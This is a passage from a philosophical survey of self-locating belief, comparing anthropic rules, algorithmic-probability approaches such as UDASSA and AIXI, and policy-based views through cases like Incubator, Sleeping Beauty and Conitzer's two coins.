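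### Red and green lights

Isaacs and colleagues adapt a case from Ruth Weintraub in which there are certain to be three people. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them sees a red light and two see green. If it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. You see red. This seems to be evidence for tails, and its strength seems clear, because you were twice as likely to see red if the coin landed tails. But the compartmentalised rule leaves your credence in tails at 1/2, because someone sees red either way.

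This objection is stronger than those about the Doomsday argument or the presumptuous philosopher because the number of people is the same however the coin lands. The self-sampling and self-indication rules therefore both give a credence of 2/3 in tails, whether or not your existence counts as evidence.

Michael Titelbaum avoids the problem by using the compartmentalised rule only where no possible world has more than one live centre. The restricted rule doesn't apply to the lights, but it also doesn't apply to an agent in the dark in Incubator. Where it applies, it always gives the same answer as the self-indication rule. Titelbaum handles other cases by finding similar ones that meet the restriction. Isaacs and colleagues think this method would also lead to the self-indication rule's answers in their models of many universes.

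Neal has a better reply. The people who see red differ in other ways, and if your total experience has a small chance $\epsilon$ of occurring in any one of them, the odds on tails are $2-\epsilon$ to 1. This gives the right answer for almost any realistic version of the case. But anyone who uses this reply must also use the details of an agent's experience in Incubator, and will then usually answer 1/3 in the dark. I don't see how a defender of the rule can use small differences between people to get the right answer about the lights, but ignore them to keep the answer 1/2 in Incubator.

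### A coin toss that should not matter

Suppose one person is in a black room, or two people are in separate black rooms, with a chance of 1/2 each. Everyone then tosses a fair coin. Before the toss, the compartmentalised rule gives you a credence of 1/2 in being the only person. Say your coin lands heads. The chance that someone gets heads is 1/2 if there is one person and 3/4 if there are two, so your credence in being alone becomes

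$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+3/4}=\frac{2}{5}$$

If your coin lands tails, the answer is again 2/5. Isaacs and colleagues find this an odd way to change your mind, since the toss had nothing to do with how many people there are.

This is the Incubator formula with $\epsilon = 1/2$. After a second toss your credence falls to 4/11, and after many more it approaches 1/3. An agent that starts at 1/2 can therefore predict that watching anything sufficiently varied, such as a fly, will bring it to the self-indication rule's answer. *Anthropics*, a short online piece, objects that Neal's rule likewise lets the expected future probability differ from the present one. Neal can reply that any real agent starts with enough evidence that its credence can't fall far, but a defender of the compartmentalised rule who wants to keep 1/2 can't give that reply.

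Meacham discusses a similar case against his own rule. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on one day and a white room on the other. If it lands heads, a second coin determines the colour of the room for her single waking. Whichever colour she sees, her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. He then imagines worlds in which scientists make a matching brain in a vat for each experience you might have in the next second. Whatever you experience rules out many ordinary worlds but none of these.

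Meacham replies that somebody has chosen these strange worlds to fit whatever happens, and that if we allowed strange worlds of every kind, your experience would rule out many of them too. He also thinks it matters less if a rule goes wrong for people in outlandish situations than if it goes wrong for people like us. But the coin-toss case contains no worlds chosen to fit the result. Each outcome rules out some of the two-person possibilities, but a smaller proportion of them than of the one-person possibilities, because two people have two chances to match what you saw. His reply therefore works for duplicates who keep having the same experiences as you, but not for ones whose experiences vary independently.

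### Conitzer's two coins

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues against the compartmentalised rule under another name. In his example, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday, as before. She sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday, but can't tell the coins or the days apart. When she sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

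If she sees heads, the rule gives her a credence of 1/3 that the coins match, although the obvious answer is 1/2. Seeing heads rules out only the world where both coins landed tails, and the coins match in only one of the three equally probable worlds that remain. The rule also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. She therefore knows on Sunday, when her credence in a match is 1/2, that this credence will be 1/3 whenever she wakes. This violates Reflection, the principle that your present credence should equal the expected value of your future rational credence.

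If someone then tells her which day it is, two worlds remain and her credence goes back to 1/2. She knows this will happen whichever day it is, and she forgets nothing in between. Conitzer regards this as perhaps the worst violation of Reflection of the cases he considers. He notes that wanting to satisfy Reflection is one of the main reasons for answering 1/2 in the original problem.

Halpern argues that our intuitions about Reflection depend on assumptions, such as that agents know what time it is. Beauty doesn't know this until someone tells her the day, so a defender can say that Reflection doesn't apply to her earlier credence. That may explain how the two credences can differ, but it gives her no reason to think the coins probably differ.

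Beauty could instead treat her present waking as a random one from those in the actual world. The world with two heads then counts fully, the two mixed worlds count half each, and her credence in a match is 1/2. This is the self-sampling rule, and Conitzer points out a problem with it. Suppose the experimenters let her sleep through any day whose coin lands tails. When she sees heads, her credence in a match is now 1/3, although the only change is to days on which she would have seen tails. The compartmentalised rule at least gives the same answer in both versions.

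Neal's rule gives almost exactly 1/2 in both. If Beauty's experience is rare, the world with two heads has two chances to contain it, and each mixed world has one.

### When agents cannot tell what their evidence is

The compartmentalised rule's ur-prior divides each world's probability among bodies of evidence, so each centre must belong to just one of them. This is a problem if Williamson is right about evidence. On his view, a person with hands can rule out being a brain in a vat, but a brain in a vat can't rule out having hands.

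Suppose world A contains a person with hands and a brain in a vat, world B contains only a person with hands, and each world has a prior of 1/2. Given their evidence, either person with hands could be in A or B, while the brain could be in any of the three positions. Each of them has evidence that leaves open at least one position in each world, so under the compartmentalised rule they should all have a credence of 1/2 in each world.

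No ur-prior yields these credences by conditionalisation. To match the credences of the people with hands, an ur-prior would have to give the person in A the same probability as the person in B. To match the brain's credences, it would have to give the person and the brain in A *together* the same probability as the person in B. Both conditions hold only if being the brain has probability 0. But the rule divides the brain's credence in A between the two centres there, which gives it a credence of 1/4 in being the brain.

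To avoid this in general, Isaacs and colleagues say, different bodies of evidence that leave open the same centre must leave open equally many centres in its world. Here the evidence of a person with hands leaves open one centre in A, and the brain's evidence leaves open two. The self-sampling and self-indication rules don't need this condition, because their ur-priors don't depend on which centres have the same evidence.

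Meacham's two stages still give an answer in this case, so a defender could keep the procedure and give up the ur-prior over centres. That is a real loss for anyone who relies on ur-prior conditionalisation, as Dogramaci and colleagues do. Alternatively, the defender could reject Williamson's account. In Halpern's model, an agent's evidence leaves open exactly those positions where the agent would be in the same internal state. If the person with hands and the brain are in the same state, they have the same evidence and the contradiction disappears, but the person can no longer rule out being a brain in a vat.

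## The view that simpler positions are more probable

The three rules so far take the probabilities of worlds as given, for example by a fair coin, and differ over how an agent's evidence should change them. An approach from computer science instead derives the probabilities of worlds, and of positions within them, from a single ur-prior, which assigns higher probability to possibilities that shorter computer programs can specify.

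### Programs and their weights

A program is a finite string of bits, each 0 or 1, and its length is the number of bits in it. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other. Suppose someone feeds random bits to such a machine by tossing a fair coin, and each program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. Several programs may produce the same output $x$, and adding up their chances gives the *universal distribution*:

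$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ that makes the machine $U$ produce $x$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs contribute most of the sum. The length of the shortest program for $x$ is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(x)$, and $m(x)$ equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) compares a string of $n$ zeros with a string of $n$ coin tosses. The zeros have a complexity of about $\log_2 n$, since the program mainly has to specify how many there are. The tosses nearly always have a complexity of about $n$, since no program does much better than listing them. For a million symbols, the zeros have a complexity of roughly 20 bits and the tosses roughly a million.

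*Solomonoff induction*, named after Ray Solomonoff, uses a version of this distribution, $M$, to predict a sequence. After the bits $x$, the probability that the next bit is $b$ is

$$M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

In effect, the predictor discards every program whose output conflicts with the bits observed so far and averages the predictions of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. If a computable process generates the bits, the predictions almost surely converge on that process's probabilities. Nobody can carry out the calculation exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the right output. Convergence is also guaranteed only in the long run, so it is of limited use to an agent that has just started.

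Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues for giving shorter programs more weight, starting from the assumption that all programs up to some enormous length $L$ count equally. If a program of length $l$ produces our universe, so does any longer program that begins with it and continues with bits the machine never reads. There are about $2^{L-l}$ of these, so shorter programs end up with more weight. The starting assumption is less neutral than it sounds because, as Hutter points out, treating programs equally is very different from treating universes equally.

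### An agent whose input is already marked

The standard formal agent built on this prior is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating them.

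AIXI can't be unsure of its position in the way that an agent in Incubator is. Its percepts arrive in one sequence, already marked as its own, and it only has to predict how that sequence continues. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like this dualistic, and contrasts them with agents that are part of their environment and have no well-defined channels for input and output. A large environment may contain copies of the agent, so there may be no single place where its input comes in. In Incubator's tails world, neither stream of experience is marked as the agent's own.

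AIXI also has trouble with a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments that a computer can approximate from below, and that AIXI itself is not computable even in that weak sense. The true environment may therefore be missing from its hypotheses, and the usual guarantees don't apply.

Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. They prove that certain sequences of actions can keep it from learning even the simple rule that each percept repeats the last action, though they don't know whether the agent would ever choose those actions. Another variant uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which puts the agent and the environments it considers on the same level of computability. Both variants are meant to fix how an agent models its own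 actions, but they still give it a history marked as its own, so they don't help it work out which of several copies it is.

### Paying for an address

Hutter argues that a theory of the universe is incomplete unless it specifies where the observer is. A very short program can write out the binary numbers in order, and its output will eventually contain every finite string, including a full description of our universe. But the output is useless for prediction unless you know where to look in it, and specifying the location takes about as many bits as describing the universe directly. He therefore judges a theory by the combined length of two programs, one that generates a universe and one that extracts the observer's experiences from it.

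The address is usually short. He estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion. He roughly guesses that a program simulating known physics would take 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that with better compression. So it can be worth accepting a huge universe if its laws are simpler.

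UDASSA applies the same idea to self-locating belief. The name combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption", which treats the present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. The programmer Hal Finney set it out in his *Summary of UDASSA*. For a centre $i$ in a world $w$, the weight is roughly

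$$2^{-\left(\ell(w)+\ell(i\mid w)\right)}$$

where $\ell(w)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the world and $\ell(i\mid w)$ is the number of further bits needed to pick out the centre. The agent drops the centres that don't fit its evidence and scales up the rest.

The formula assumes that the shortest programs for an agent's experience have these two parts. Finney strongly suspects that they do, because a program that listed the experience directly would be much longer. He also acknowledges that the universal distribution gives weight to tables and to the number 3, and he considers only things of roughly our own nature and complexity. In the terms of the earlier sections, the weight of everything else belongs to the null centre.

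### A trillion copies

Suppose that two worlds take equally many bits to specify, and that one contains a single agent with your evidence while the other contains a trillion. In the crowded world, it takes about 40 more bits to say which of them you are, because $\log_2 10^{12}\approx 39.9$. Each copy therefore has $2^{-40}$ times the weight of the lone agent, and all of them together have

$$10^{12}\times 2^{-40}\approx 0.9$$

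times its weight. The number of copies has almost no effect on which world you should believe in. The self-indication rule would make the crowded world a trillion times more probable, which is how the Presumptuous Philosopher reaches his conclusion.

Some copies may take fewer bits to specify than others. To specify copy number $k$, a program needs bits for the number itself and more bits to mark where the number ends. These extra bits keep the total weight of the copies below a fixed limit, however many copies there are. If exactly $\log_2 k$ bits were enough, copy $k$ would have weight $1/k$, and the trillion copies together would have about 28 times the weight of the lone agent.

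This limit lets the scheme handle infinite populations. The scheme also gives usable credences for the machine that makes $2^k$ agents if its coin first lands heads on toss $k$, where the self-indication rule gave none. If it takes $k$ bits to pick out one of $2^k$ agents, the lower probability of each position offsets the larger number of agents, and each $k$ keeps its ordinary chance of $2^{-k}$.

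However, the cancellation depends on the address adding to the description's length only in the crowded world. If the shortest way to pick out an agent is to give its coordinates in space, and the two worlds are the same size, then an address is as long in the world with one agent as in the world with a trillion. The crowded world then has a trillion times the weight, just as under the self-indication rule. If the trillion copies are spread over a proportionately larger world, the coordinates become longer and the advantage disappears.

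Incubator shows how much this matters. Recording how a fair coin landed takes one bit either way, so we can treat the heads and tails worlds as equally long. Everything then depends on how the program picks out the agent:

| How the program picks out the agent | Relative weights of H1, T1, T2 | Heads, in the dark | Heads, after seeing "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By cell number, with both numbers equally long | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
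| As "the agent", with one more bit if there are two | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| By cell number, with one more bit for cell 2 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

The first row agrees with the self-indication rule and the second with the self-sampling rule. The third agrees with neither. Under it, an agent that knows the coin landed tails is twice as confident of being in cell 1 as in cell 2. So we can't use the universal distribution to choose between the two rules until someone specifies which pointing program is shortest.

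### Which machine, and which way of pointing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks we are close to clueless about how the shortest program would find a person. In one example, God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. The people are in rooms numbered with primes, their hats get steadily larger in one direction, and singing pigeons sit on some of the hats. The self-indication rule gives heads a probability of 1/10, and the self-sampling rule gives it 1/2 if these people are the only ones in the reference class. To apply UDASSA, we would have to know whether the shortest program finds people by their room numbers, their hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of. The program might not even have separate parts for describing the world and locating a person in it, since the same bits could do both.

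A related difficulty is that the probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can imitate any other after reading a prefix of fixed length, so their measures of complexity differ by at most a constant. In ordinary prediction, enough data outweighs the constant, but no data can do this for two copies with the same experiences, because nothing they observe favours one position over the other. If switching machines adds 40 bits, the length of five typed characters, to the address of only one copy, the odds between them change by a factor of about a trillion.

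Carlsmith also objects to favouring places that are easy to specify. He uses a machine with a three-symbol alphabet, so each extra symbol divides a program's weight by three. If programs locate people by room number, written in binary, a person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of an identical person in room 10. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. On this view, you should be 75% confident each time that you are in room 1, so you should accept a bet that wins $30 there and loses $70 in room 2. You will accept it both times and lose $40. Carlsmith also doesn't expect to walk out and find that he was in room 1 three times out of four, which seems reasonable.

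Infinitely many copies can't all have the same positive probability, so a defender can say that some favouritism is unavoidable. But this doesn't explain why two copies should be treated unequally. Carlsmith considers a milder reply, that we should spread our credence evenly in ordinary cases because we don't know which addresses are shortest. This gives sensible answers, but the universal distribution then contributes very little to them.

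Christiano sees an advantage in letting some copies count for more. Suppose a simulated person runs on a computer two atoms thick, which someone then splits into two computers one atom thick. It would be strange if the split created a second person's worth of experience, and nobody could say exactly when it happened. On Christiano's account, a program can point to either layer of the thick computer, so it already has twice the weight of a thin one, and the split leaves the total weight unchanged. Dai points out the awkward consequence that a person on the thick computer should apparently be indifferent between moving to a thin one and facing a 50% chance of being switched off.

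Carlsmith also wonders why he should find himself to be a person at all, since a particle seems much easier to specify in the language of physics. Finney avoids the question by considering only things like ourselves. Carlsmith concedes that the earlier rules don't explain why one is an agent either, but they aren't meant to derive everything from simplicity.

### From one moment to the next

Dai came to think that UDASSA lacks something people need when they make decisions, a probability distribution over their own future experiences. Suppose that someone copies you and then copies the copy, so that there are three of you. Before the copying, should you expect to end up as the original with a probability of 1/2 or 1/3? UDASSA doesn't settle this, because it assigns weights to the three final moments of experience without specifying which earlier moments they continue. Dai eventually abandoned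 it in favour of choosing a policy without any self-locating credence.

Dai (2007) also warned, in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, that because the scheme is restricted to computable worlds, an AI programmed with it could never accept that non-computable phenomena exist, whatever evidence it saw. He still regarded the scheme as a possible stepping stone to a more general account of rationality.

The missing link between moments matters in a game from the LessWrong forum, described in *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*. A powerful being called Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you. Because it takes one more bit to say which copy you are, you are 50% confident that you were not copied and 25% confident of being each copy. Omega later shoots one of the copies, chosen in advance, without telling anyone else whether there was a copy. The post assumes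 that the survivor no longer needs the extra bit, so you are now 50% confident that you were copied. Omega offers three deals in chocolate bars:

| Deal | Not copied | Copy who survives | Copy who is shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Also before the shooting | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| After the shooting | −2 | +2.1 | no deal |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Each deal looks favourable at the time, but nobody gains overall and both copies lose.

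Commenters replied that the last step miscalculates the probabilities. Being alive rules out your being the copy who was shot and leaves the remaining possibilities in the proportion 1/2 to 1/4, so you should be only 1/3 confident that you were copied and should refuse the third deal. The post's author answered that a program could identify you by your history, which after the shooting matches only one person. But the dead copy still exists in the past, so a program that ignores it has to be longer, to specify someone who lives beyond a certain time. Another commenter pointed out that if the program identifies you by coordinates, you should be 2/3 confident from the start that you were copied and should refuse the first deal.

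The reply about evidence works for Solomonoff induction, which assigns probabilities to whole histories and then conditionalises. UDASSA may not be able to use it. If each moment of experience gets its weight from the shortest programs for that moment alone, the survivor's weight can rise once there is only one such person to find. A defender could assign weights to histories instead, but would then have to say what makes two moments part of the same history, the question Dai thought the scheme left open.

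### Starting from the agent's present state

Müller's *algorithmic idealism* begins with the question of what an agent should expect to experience next. Müller describes an agent at a moment by its *self state*, an abstract pattern that, for a person, might correspond to how the neurons are connected. His first postulate is that the self state determines everything that can be said about the agent at that moment, including what to infer about its past and future. His second is that each possible next state has the probability that a universal method of induction would assign it, given the present state.

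On this view, wondering which of several identical copies one is is a mistake, because the agent is the pattern that every copy realises. In Incubator, there is no fact about which cell an agent in the dark is really in, but the agent can still ask what number it will see.

Müller developed a simple version called the bit model. A self state is a finite string of bits, and the next state adds one more bit, with a probability given by Solomonoff induction. Something counts as a prediction of the model only if it holds for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine, but it also means that the main results concern agents that have gathered a lot of data. The model therefore apparently gives no definite probability for the number that an agent one second old is about to see.

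The bit model explains why an agent might seem to live in an orderly world. For any computable process $\mu$, the agent's experiences will come to follow $\mu$'s probabilities with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. This lower bound is higher for simpler processes. An agent whose experiences follow a simple process can treat itself as part of an external world with simple laws, although on Müller's account that world is not fundamental.

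The view differs most from the earlier rules when the copies of an agent have different futures. Suppose the universe contains one ordinary brain in your present state and an enormous number of Boltzmann brains in the same state. Azhar and colleagues would count them all and expect you to see what most of them see next. Müller thinks the number is irrelevant and that you should expect an ordinary day on Earth, because induction extends the regularities in your memory. UDASSA might give a similar answer if Boltzmann brains take many more bits to locate than ordinary brains, but whether they do depends on the addresses.

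Müller accepts a strange consequence of this. If you simulate a person called Charlie and place a giant pink rabbit beside her house, which nothing in her past could have led her to expect, you will see the simulated Charlie react with surprise. But adding the rabbit does not change her self state, so it does not change the chances of what she will experience next, and she will most likely experience a world without the rabbit. What you see happen to her is then no longer a good guide to what she experiences.

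It is hard to see what could test this. Anyone outside the simulation can only observe the surprised Charlie, who will report having seen the rabbit. Müller accepts that others can't check such predictions, but argues that we should trust them because the same theory agrees with ordinary physics where people can check it. That agreement is weak support, since ordinary physics combined with a rule for counting copies could match the same observations. The revised survey *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) acknowledges that its original version sometimes presented proposed solutions as established results, and now describes the approach as an active research programme.

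The bit model also can't represent forgetting, because its states only grow. Müller calls this the erasure problem and is trying to construct a version that drops this restriction but keeps the main theorems. Under the restriction, if a machine creates an agent with a thousand bits of installed memory, the model treats the shorter strings at the start of that memory as the agent's earlier states, even though the machine has only just switched the agent on.

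## The view that a starting agent needs a policy and no self-locating credence

Most of the rules so far specify how confident an agent that knows the coin landed tails should be that it is in cell 1. Some writers think any credence is permissible, and others think there is no such probability. The agent still has to act, but perhaps it only needs a *policy*, a plan that assigns an action to each body of evidence it might have. Both agents in the tails world can follow the same policy without either having a credence about which of the two it is.

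### Pure and superficial uncertainty

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) calls uncertainty *superficially self-locating* when the centres an agent is unsure about all belong to different possible worlds. Someone who wakes up without an alarm doesn't know what time it is, but in each possible world they wake only once that morning. Biology determines when they wake, so their credences should reflect what they know about how long people sleep. An outsider could have the same credences about when that person wakes.

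Uncertainty is *pure* when the centres all belong to the same world. Adlam uses the philosopher Adam Elga's story of a man who believes he is Dr Evil and receives a credible message that someone has made a duplicate of Dr Evil with exactly the same experiences. He no longer knows which of the two he is. There are physical facts about each of them, but no physical process put *him* in one position rather than the other. An outsider has nothing to be unsure about, because an outsider can pick out one of the two only by specifying which one it is.

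A small difference between copies can make pure uncertainty superficial. Suppose two copies wake up, one with hair dyed blue and the other with hair dyed green, and one of the dyes stings the eyes. The copy with sore eyes can ask whether the sore-eyed copy has blue hair, which is an ordinary question about the dyes. Likewise, a fly in one of the two dark cells would make the agents' uncertainty about their cell numbers superficial.

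Incubator mixes the two kinds, because the agent also doesn't know how the coin landed. Adlam allows that there may be a correct way to divide credence among worlds, but thinks an agent may split each world's share among its centres however it likes. So the agent in the dark should presumably give heads 1/2 and may divide the other 1/2 between T1 and T2 in any way. She also argues that purely self-locating information shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about which world is actual, which would leave heads at 1/2 after the agent sees a 1. These answers match the compartmentalised rule's, except that the rule divides credence equally between T1 and T2. They have the same problem with the red and green lights, unless the people differ in some way that makes the question of who sees red superficial.

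### Credences as a record of what one cares about

A credence might be correct because it helps an agent get what it wants. To test this idea, Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, imagines seven duplicates who wake up with hair in the seven colours of the rainbow. Suppose they bet on the colour of their own hair before seeing it. They all think alike, so they all place the same bet. If betting strategy $S$ wins $W_S(i)$ for duplicate $i$, their shared goal might be to maximise

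$$G=\sum_i c_i W_S(i)$$

where $c_i$ is how much they care about duplicate $i$'s winnings. They will then bet exactly as if their credence in being duplicate $i$ were

$$p_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

If they care about everyone equally, each credence is 1/7. If they learn that the red-haired duplicate will die before she can spend anything, they may decide to ignore her winnings, and the credence for each of the other six is then 1/6.

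The goal alone fixes these credences, so no experiment could show that they are wrong. In an ordinary gamble, by contrast, someone who wants to win as much as possible over many coin tosses still has to find out how often the coin lands heads. Adlam concludes that in practice a pure self-locating credence is a *caring measure*, a term she takes from Hilary Greaves's work on quantum mechanics. Rationality rules out negative weights, which would lead the copies to accept bets that are certain to lose, but it doesn't otherwise determine how much anyone should care about each of their copies.

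She also adapts a stranger case from David Albert. Five copies spend a year in comas, on rations proportional to the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each then bets on which number is hers. To maximize their total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them have that number. But they might care more about the heavier copies, on the grounds that more is better, and all bet on 10.

This argument works less well for a duplicate who, as most people would, wants to win money only for herself. Her goal doesn't determine the weights $c_i$, because she still has to ask how likely she is to be each of the seven. Adlam replies that no strategy could favour her over the others. And since she only ever sees one outcome, the facts can't support any credence except 1 for that outcome and 0 for the rest. So experience could never correct her credence, but it might still be right for some other reason,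 and the reason usually proposed is indifference.

### Indifference without a process

Centre indifference gives each of the seven duplicates a probability of 1/7, whatever they care about. Adlam compares it to the ordinary principle of indifference, under which outcomes are equally probable when no information distinguishes them. The probabilities that principle gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities, a problem known as *Bertrand's paradox*. A die has a 1/6 chance of landing on one if we count its six sides, but a 1/2 chance if we count only "one" and "not one". We can choose between these divisions by studying how people throw the die and recording the results, and the best division usually matches a symmetry in the process. No process assigned a duplicate to her body, so there seems to be no similar reason to divide the possibilities by duplicate instead of, say, by mass.

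The philosopher David Builes defends centre indifference on the grounds that it does specify what to count, which is maximally specific centres. Adlam answers that a rule to always count the sides of a die would be just as definite, and would be wrong about loaded dice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because rolling a loaded die can show that rule to be wrong, while nothing could show centre indifference to be wrong. Adlam takes this as a sign that no reasons bear on the question, however the possibilities are divided. In an ordinary case there are reasons, which happen to balance under one division and would not balance under another.

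Elga has an argument for equal credences that doesn't just assume them. Al and a duplicate are asleep while someone tosses a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and then both wake up. Let $a$ be the credence each has in being Al, however the coin landed. In a second case, only one of them wakes, Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, and whoever wakes knows this. That person should have a credence of 10% in heads. Elga thinks that in the first case, too, each should have a credence of 10% in heads *given* that they are either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. So

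$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a+0.9(1-a)}=0.1$$

which makes $a$ equal to 1/2.

Adlam accepts the 10% in the second case, where the uncertainty is superficial, but denies that it fixes any conditional credence in the first. This is consistent, but it has a drawback. If someone in the first case had a different value of $a$ and then learned that they were either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, they would have to drop their earlier conditional credence, even though they had forgotten nothing and had learned only something they had already considered.

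### No probability of being this agent

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*, dadadarren (2020) takes the more radical position that these probabilities don't exist. *Anthropics and Embedded Agency* summarises this approach, called *perspective-based reasoning*. On this view, thinking from a point of view is more basic than thinking objectively, and a point of view is like an axiom, which we can only take as given. The view also holds that we shouldn't combine reasoning from different points of view, just as we wouldn't combine theorems from different geometries.

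A self-locating probability combines the first-person perspective with an outside one. "I" picks someone out only from the first-person perspective, whereas treating a group of agents alike requires looking at them from outside. From outside, the probability that a randomly chosen agent in the tails world is in cell 1 is 1/2, but an agent has no right to assume that it is that randomly chosen agent. Rejecting self-locating probabilities still allows a driver to think they are probably in the slower of two lanes, because some process put more cars in that lane.

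A commenter called ike objected that a copy can have expectations about whether it was the original, since it could ask a reliable being and would expect one answer or the other. dadadarren replied that even if the answer were on the back of a piece of paper in front of the copy, the copy would have no rational way to assign it a probability. When another commenter asked about choices that depend on such beliefs, dadadarren answered that a purely self-interested agent has no rational choice to make. This is hard to accept. Suppose a bet pays an agent a million dollars if it is in cell 1 and costs it a penny if it is in cell 2. On this view, an agent that knows the coin landed tails has no self-interested reason to take the bet.

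### The right sample space

Ape in the coat argues in *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence* that the framework of centred worlds is mistaken. Ordinary probability theory starts with an experiment we can imagine repeating and a *sample space* of outcomes, exactly one of which happens on each trial. A statement has a probability only if it has a single truth value on each trial. The Sleeping Beauty problem has only two outcomes, heads and tails. "Today is Monday" would be true at one waking in a tails trial and false at the other, so it has no probability. "Beauty wakes on Monday" has a probability of 1, so learning it leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Incubator would work the same way, because someone is in cell 1 on every trial.

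The post treats another case less strictly. If one clone of you is in Paris and another is in California, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to your being in each place. But each place has a clone in it on every trial, just as both wakings happen on every tails trial. "I am in Paris" is true or false on each trial only if "I" already refers to one particular person. One reader pointed out that the answer then depends entirely on a theory of personal identity. Another noted that a bookmaker could offer Beauty a bet on whether it is Monday, and the question would have a definite answer.

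Ape in the coat also defends the answer of 1/3 in Conitzer's case of the two coins, comparing it to a family with two children, at least one of whom is a boy. The chance that both are boys is 1/3 if that is all you learn. But if you meet one of the children at random and he is a boy, the chance that the other is also a boy is 1/2, and seeing today's coin seems more like meeting a child. The post's simulations show that 1/3 gives fair odds if Beauty bets once per trial, and 1/2 gives fair odds if she bets each time she sees heads. The post attributes this difference to the number of bets, since she bets twice when both coins land heads, and not to a change in probability.

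### What to pay for a ticket

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) builds a theory of action on similar reasoning. Suppose each agent in Incubator can buy a ticket in the dark for a price $x$, and the ticket pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The agents are identical, so if there are two, either both buy or neither does. Calculating whether to buy requires no probabilities other than the coin's.

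If an agent values the total that all the agents gain, heads means one loss of $x$ and tails means two gains of $1-x$. The expected value of buying is

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

so the agent should pay up to 2/3. If it values the average gain, the second agent makes no difference, and the expected value is

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$$

so it should pay up to 1/2. The first agent acts as if it followed the self-indication rule, and the second as if it followed the self-sampling rule.

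When the lights come on, the prices agents will pay still match the credences in tails that the two rules give an agent in cell 1. Suppose only an agent that sees a 1 can buy a ticket. An agent that values the total will pay up to 1/2. An agent that values the average will pay up to 1/3, because the agent in cell 2 gets nothing, which halves the average gain from tails.

Even the problem of the reference class has a counterpart. If the agent values the average over a population that includes $n$ other people, it should pay up to

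$$\frac{2(1+n)}{4+3n}$$

This is 1/2 when $n$ is 0 and approaches 2/3 as $n$ grows. The self-sampling rule's credence in tails changes in exactly the same way if the reference class includes those $n$ people.

Armstrong argues that an agent that already exists should still care about the expected value over both outcomes of the coin. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty can commit herself to a price on Sunday. Nobody exists beforehand to do this in Incubator, so he adds the principle that how a problem came about is irrelevant. Agents in Incubator should make the same decision as copies of an earlier person would if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities were the same. Someone who accepts the self-indication rule could object that the cases differ, because Beauty was certain to wake and an agent in Incubator was not certain to exist.

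Selfishness turns out to be harder to define than altruism. Armstrong calls the two possible agents Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that each is equally likely to be the one that heads creates. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses $x$ only in the heads worlds where she exists. Her expected gain is

$$\tfrac14(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-\tfrac34x$$

and she should pay up to 2/3. If she also identifies with Snow White in the heads worlds where only Snow White exists, because their minds are the same, she should pay up to 1/2. So a selfish agent has to decide whether a world where somebody else exists in its place counts as a loss to it, which is hardly easier than choosing between the two rules.

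Armstrong thinks his theory removes the paradox from the Presumptuous Philosopher. A philosopher who values the total winnings of everyone like him should accept enormous odds in favour of the more crowded theory, because a huge number of philosophers will win if it is true. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, though Armstrong's own results support this only for the kind of selfishness tied to the mind. This seems to explain the philosopher's bets better than it answers the physicists' question about which theory to believe.

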